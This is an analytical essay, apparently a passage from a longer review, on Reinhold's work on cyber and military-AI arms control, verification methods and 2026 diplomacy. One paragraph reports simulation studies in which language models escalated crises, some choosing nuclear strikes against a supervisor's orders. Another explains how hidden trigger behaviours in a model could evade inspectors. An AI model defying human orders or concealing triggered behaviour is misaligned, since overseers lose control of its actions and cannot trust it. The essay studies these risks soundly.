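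The experts most often mentioned the lack of political will and of a definition of a cyber weapon. One said that there are no cyber weapons, only scripts and exploitable flaws. The experts also named dual use, verification, rapid technical change and the private ownership of most networks as obstacles. Their answers largely agree with the literature, but some of them had written part of it, which makes the agreement weaker confirmation. Most of the experts were political scientists, and Reinhold warns in his dissertation that limited technical knowledge may have made them too pessimistic.

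Pleil and her co-authors conclude that states should prohibit and sanction certain uses of cyber tools rather than the tools themselves. Governments would then not have to count or define weapons. But a ban on attacking hospitals means little unless someone can establish who attacked one, so Pleil and her co-authors call for an independent and credible way to attribute attacks. Attribution good enough to enforce such a ban would also support a threat of punishment, so this kind of arms control gives states a rule to enforce through deterrence rather than a replacement for it.

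### Two objections to arms control

Tobias Burgers and David Robinson reject cyber arms control as unworkable in *Keep Dreaming* (2018). In *Myth #11* (2019), Reinhold treats the claim that arms control is impossible in cyberspace as a myth. He answers Burgers and Robinson in one sentence of his dissertation, arguing that technical features of cyberspace need not prevent arms control. His evidence is a model that he and Reuter developed to classify malicious programs by measurable features, from their development to their deployment. They tried the model on three cases, and it can classify a program before anyone has used it.

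The model reasonably answers the complaint that nobody can define a cyber weapon, but it does not help an inspector find one. The inspector must already have the program to apply the model, and a state can keep copies anywhere in the world.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue more generally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to show that each side is complying with an agreement may also reveal enough to make a state easier to attack. Where no level of inspection can show compliance without creating this danger, states go on arming even if they would all prefer a treaty. Cyber weapons look like an especially hard case, because an inspector who searched a military network thoroughly enough to rule out hidden exploits would also learn how to break into it. The experts in the interview study feared this.

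Reinhold's technical proposals can be read as attempts to escape the trade-off. Reinhold and colleagues designed ExTRUST to reveal only matches, and the system for proving non-involvement conceals individual machines. Elsewhere, Reinhold and Reuter suggest watching external signs such as a facility's power use, but concede that closer monitoring is harder to negotiate. Yet ExTRUST protects secrets largely by not trying to verify what a state holds, so it avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe without solving it.

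### The war in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some experts expected states to use cyber operations in war mainly for spying, while others thought digital attacks could largely replace troops. Reinhold and Reuter compared these expectations with public reports of the war. Russia began with a cyberattack on the KA-Sat satellite network. The attack disabled terminals in Ukraine and other countries and must have taken months to prepare. After that, conventional weapons did most of the damage. A missile takes less preparation than a cyberattack, and its effect on a building is easier to predict.

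Reinhold and Reuter think Russia had planned for a short war and had few further cyber operations ready. Its troops also relied on Ukrainian telephone networks, which gave Russia a reason not to destroy them. Ukraine had many small internet providers, and foreign governments and companies quickly helped to restore its communications. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that cyberattacks are unlikely to replace troops, but they warn that their evidence comes largely from news reports and security companies and is hard to check.

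The war in Ukraine has so far given little support to the fear that a cyberattack alone could bring down a country. But Reinhold and Reuter still expect armies to conclude that they need more hidden access to foreign systems before the next war, and to keep more software flaws secret in order to get it. They want international rules to contain this. However, a dispersed network, spare equipment and prompt assistance helped Ukraine, and none of these threatens a neighbour. Ukraine's experience supports Schulze's case for resilience at least as well as Reinhold's case for arms control.

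### The talks at the United Nations

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. Its successor failed in 2017 because members disagreed about how international law applies to responses to cyberattacks. A later group reached a consensus in 2021, but after the invasion of Ukraine Reinhold and Reuter thought its prospects were poor.

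The talks survived, and in July 2025 a UN working group agreed to create the first permanent forum of its kind, as Meyer (2026) reports in *Global Cyber Security*. Meyer adds that technology and great-power rivalry have moved faster than the effort to agree on norms. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles and holds two sessions a year, each a week long, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). An organisational meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The first substantive session took place from 20 to 24 July.

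The forum's mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weak defences, but not limits on cyber weapons. At the July session Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). But earlier Russian proposals also stressed each state's right to control the information on its national networks, which other governments regard as a threat to free speech. A binding treaty on those terms could restrict speech more than it restricts exploits. Russia also wants to improve the UN's directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, a much smaller step that could still help in cases like that of 2017, when Saudi Arabia had no working contact in Tehran.

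## 2021 to 2026: the same reasoning applied to military AI

Reinhold applied the argument to AI in 2022, in a book on military AI and arms control that he edited with Niklas Schörnig. In his own chapter, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, he looks for limits that states could place on AI and ways to verify them. *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter he wrote with Reuter for the same book, examines how AI will affect cyber weapons. They revised it as *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons* (2024) but hardly changed the argument.

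### What carries over and what differs

Reinhold and Reuter argue that AI is technically just software, so it shares most of the features that make cyber weapons hard to control. Anyone who holds a trained model can easily copy it and its training data, and store the copies in several countries. The code does not show whether its owner means to use it in a hospital or in a missile, so a foreign government can only rely on what the owner says.

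Inspectors also have nothing to count when they assess military AI. Jervis's states could at least judge a neighbour by the number of its guns, but only someone who has an AI system can test how well it performs.

AI differs from cyber weapons in who controls it. North Korea became a cyber power cheaply, whereas Reinhold's chapter points out that a few firms and states lead in AI and want to keep that lead. The newsletter post *artificial intelligence arms control*, which introduces a paper co-written with Michaela Dodge, argues that a great power will need independent, cutting-edge AI for both its economy and its armed forces. If governments think this way, fear is only part of their motive, and a state that wants to stay ahead will keep competing even if its rival turns out to be peaceful.

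Reinhold also expects armies to adopt AI because it is fast, whether or not it performs better than what they already have. Reinhold and Reuter add that civilian security companies already use AI, which pressures military planners to follow for a "supposed" advantage. As in 1914, a mistaken belief about the technology could be enough to start an arms race.

### When machines answer attacks

Because defenders of large networks have ever more data to search and less time to react, Reinhold and Reuter expect them to hand over more decisions to software, until one state's program may be fighting another's without human involvement. The idea predates the current AI boom. They cite MonsterMind, an NSA-backed program revealed by Edward Snowden's disclosures, as an early case of planning for automatic attacks.

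In a hypothetical case, state A lets a program guard its electricity network. The program finds an intruder and compares the code with samples from earlier attacks. The code resembles state B's because the attacker, state C, has imitated B's methods. A's program breaks into the computers in B that seem to be directing the attack and disables them. B's program registers this as an unprovoked intrusion and breaks into A's computers in return. Before officials in either country have read the first report, each government has evidence that the other attacked it.

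Attributing cyberattacks was already slow and uncertain, and Reinhold and Reuter describe several ways in which AI could make it worse. Poor training or one-sided data may lead a program to blame the wrong culprit. An attacker who steals the model and its training data can rebuild the program and test false trails until one of them works, though only if the model stays the same, so frequent retraining would prevent this. Afterwards, nobody may be able to reconstruct why the program blamed a particular state, so the accusing government could not explain itself to the accused government when an explanation would help most.

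The danger comes from allowing the program to act abroad. If A's program had only blocked the intruder inside A's own network, its mistake about B would have harmed nobody in B. Acting abroad is the hacking back that Reinhold and Schulze had criticised in 2017, except that now nobody stops to think before the program acts.

A human supervisor may not restore that pause. Researchers are working on AI that can explain its decisions, but Reinhold and Reuter doubt that anyone could use an explanation during an attack that unfolds almost instantly. Operators under time pressure also tend to accept what the machine suggests.

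Their account is a forecast that rests on no experiment, but there is some experimental evidence on escalation by language models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2024 study in which five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful moves were more common. A 2025 study of twelve newer models also found catastrophic choices, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent them. Both studies were role-playing exercises in which no human could block a decision, so they are stronger evidence for keeping such a human than for how an army's software would behave.

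### Limits on the parts of a system

Because an AI system is hard to define as a whole, Reinhold divides it into training data, classifiers, model and effector, and looks for limits that fit each part. The table gives example limits for an imaginary drone that recognises targets in camera pictures.

| Part | In the drone | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled pictures from which the system learns | No pictures that teach it to find people |
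| Classifiers | The sorting of what it sees into "tank", "lorry" and so on | No category for people as targets |
| Model | The trained program that does the recognising | Only a registered version may fly |
| Effector | The missile and its release mechanism | No release without a human command |

The dual-use problem also arises with training data. A drone trained without pictures of people cannot deliberately target them, but it also cannot recognise a crowd next to a tank and hold its fire. The effector is the easiest part to inspect because it is a physical object, although software may control its release.

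One of Reinhold's checks is to train a clean model on the data the state has declared. Inspectors can then compare its outputs with those of the model in service on the drone. If the drone's model reacts to people and the clean model does not, the drone's model was probably trained on data the state did not declare.

The comparison is never exact. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two models trained on the same data will differ a little even if nobody has tampered with them. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a state may be able to hide a rare behaviour among them. The check fails completely if the state has added examples that teach the forbidden behaviour to the declared data, because the clean model then learns it too. It also fails if the state shows inspectors one model and deploys another.

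Reinhold and Reuter have a partial answer to this last trick. Inspectors could calculate a digital seal, a long number that changes if anyone alters the program. By recalculating it later, they would notice a substitution in any drone they examine, but not in drones they never see.

Another check is to test the model with trigger inputs, chosen to bring out a particular response. Inspectors might show the drone a picture of a soldier and see whether it marks a target. This works if they know what to look for. Suppose instead that the forbidden response occurs for a share *p* of all possible pictures, and that they try *n* pictures at random. The chance that they find it is

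1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one picture in a million contains the trigger, testing ten thousand pictures has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A state that wants to cheat can make the trigger rarer still, for example by using an odd pattern that only its own forces know.

Reinhold and Reuter also want to use AI for inspections. A sealed program could examine a secret object and report only whether it is a weapon, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. They consider it an advantage here that nobody can see how the program reaches its result, although they consider the same opacity a danger when AI is used to attribute an attack to a country. A state accused of cheating on the basis of such an inspection would surely object to the opacity too. A more modest use is to search for altered copies of known attack code. Exact comparison misses these,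 but a trained program can estimate how similar two samples are.

Reinhold thinks confidence-building measures are not enough by themselves, because they rely largely on states' own declarations. Those declarations are weak evidence when nothing else distinguishes a civilian system from a military one. However, he has no reliable way to check them, and he admits that the possibility of undetected cheating is a "game stopper" for now. Remedies that depend on verifying AI software are therefore still at the research stage.

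### Watching the electricity

Hardware is a more promising target for arms control than software, because chips cannot be copied like files. Reinhold and Reuter had earlier proposed that inspectors of military cyber facilities measure power use, cooling, bandwidth and staff numbers. These measurements suit large-scale AI much better than cyber weapons. The computers of Germany's small unit for hacking foreign systems, for example, would hardly have affected a facility's power use.

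An H100, a chip used for AI, draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Under the proposed agreement, inspectors would look for such sites using satellites, waste heat and power consumption. They might also visit aluminium smelters, whose large power supply could hide a data centre. Inspectors would also use chip sales records and inventories, which have no equivalent for software exploits.

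*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that companies renting out computing power already record chip-hours, power draw and bandwidth for commercial reasons. But inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power draw alone, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for this method. Reinhold's dual-use problem therefore reappears, though in a milder form, because inspectors can at least find the building and ask what is going on inside.

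The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties. Weaker earlier systems did fail, especially one that focused on declared nuclear plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting the country. Baker thinks checks on AI chips could become about as manageable as nuclear ones, provided engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them and governments start with a limited system they can later extend.

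This covers only the training of large models. Once a model exists, a state can copy it to many smaller machines, and satellite images would not show which drones carry it. Monitoring computing power could slow the development of the next generation of military AI, but it would reveal little about weapons that use existing models.

### The arrival of general-purpose models

In 2022 Reinhold expected military AI to consist of single-purpose systems, and he set general-purpose ones aside. That simplification was reasonable for a drone that recognises tanks, but it is now outdated. Arms manufacturers have since formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect the most advanced general-purpose models to become part of existing military tools.

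The division into parts works less well for these models. Most of their training data is not military, so a state could declare all of it without revealing anything about how its army uses the model. They also have no fixed list of categories to restrict, since a user can ask for a new one in a sentence. Retraining a clean model would cost about as much as training the original. Trigger inputs are harder to choose because the system accepts almost any text. Of the four limits in the table, only the one on the effector still applies largely unchanged.

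General models are easier to inspect in one respect, because training them takes large data centres that satellites can find. For these models, chips are therefore a more promising target for arms control than the finished weapon, where Reinhold mainly looked.

### AI and software flaws

AI could also disrupt the trade in software flaws that Reinhold's earlier work focused on. Cheap automated searches for flaws could add to the one general advantage that Slayton attributed to attackers, but they would also let manufacturers check a whole program before selling it. Owners of old machines that nobody updates would benefit least.

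Evidence that attackers use AI does not establish whether it helps attackers or defenders more. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His statement shows what Washington fears, and perhaps what attackers do, but not how many flaws the same kind of model helps defenders repair.

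AI's effect on secrecy may matter more to Reinhold's argument than its effect on the offence-defence balance. If many parties search the same code with similar tools, they should find the same flaws more often. If outsiders rediscover a flaw with probability *r* each year, the chance that it is still secret after three years is (1 − *r*)³. The chance is 84 per cent with the RAND estimate of 5.7 per cent a year, and 51 per cent with a rate of 20 per cent. If AI raised the rate to 50 per cent, an illustrative guess, the chance would fall to about 12 per cent.

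Hoarding exploits would then be worth less, and ExTRUST would produce more matches. But a government that expects to lose an exploit soon has a reason to use it soon. In Jervis's terms, this is an incentive to strike first, so faster discovery could shrink stockpiles while making crises more dangerous.

### For and against controlling AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the American think tank CNAS, sets out the sceptics' view that a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses will be exceptionally hard to control. It accepts that a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach. This does not conflict with Reinhold's position, since he wants limits on particular parts and uses.

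Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, favour arms control but say bluntly that it is unprepared for AI. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and methods for looking inside a model are still too immature to convince all experts, let alone a hostile government. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and see confidence-building measures as useful in the meantime. They give these measures a larger role than Reinhold does.

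They also count "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" as arms control. Under this proposal, states would sabotage any rival that sought dominance in AI. It is really a form of deterrence, and it would require every participant to maintain the hidden access to foreign systems that Reinhold wants to reduce.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more hopeful argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, which considers a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. On these assumptions, the risks of pre-emptive attack and of losing control of the AI would be so great that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. The situation is then a Stag Hunt, in which a state's only reason to race is fear that others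 will.

Fear can still lead a state to race even if it would prefer that both sides hold back. For example, a state might get 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. It does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance that the other is racing is below one half. If falling behind would be fatal, so that the 0 becomes −8, the limit drops to one in ten. Verification helps because it can bring the state's estimate below that limit.

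Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this, since a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy. The commercial models now entering defence work are much less separate. If a weapon brings only a gradual advantage, a state may well prefer to be the only one racing, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

Reinhold's colleagues have continued to look for ways AI could help arms control. The CNTR Monitor 2025, by researchers in Frankfurt and Darmstadt, covers AI in military planning, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and the use of AI for verification. According to PEASEC, it also warns that competition over chips is creating new dependencies between states. PRIF lists Reinhold as a co-author of the volume, but Christian Reuter and Stefka Schmid wrote its chapter on the AI race, so that chapter is not evidence of Reinhold's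 own view. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), based on a workshop that summer, also calls arms control a neglected field in which new technology offers significant opportunities.

### What governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on a text about autonomous weapons. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* ("Germany Keeps the Door Open on Lethal Autonomous Weapons") that the text is not binding. The United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night. Any decision to negotiate a treaty had to wait for a review conference in November.

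The United States and China took a separate first step the same month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) China confirmed both in nearly the same words but wrote "AI" instead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthrough.

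In the hypothetical night attack on the electricity network, such a channel would let A call B before either side escalated further. This would be useful and take little effort to set up, but A would still have to explain what its program had done and why, and Reinhold and Reuter fear that A could not do so.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Afterwards, Bessent said both had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

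The promise does not define "major", and a counter-intrusion by a defensive program might not qualify. It also requires only that a human be involved, so an officer who approves the machine's suggestion within seconds would satisfy it. Satellite images cannot show whether there is such an officer.

The competition continued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, when the American commerce department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Hearing a rival describe technological superiority as self-defence gives the Chinese government an obvious reason to build its own chips, and Bessent said that China was trying to do so.
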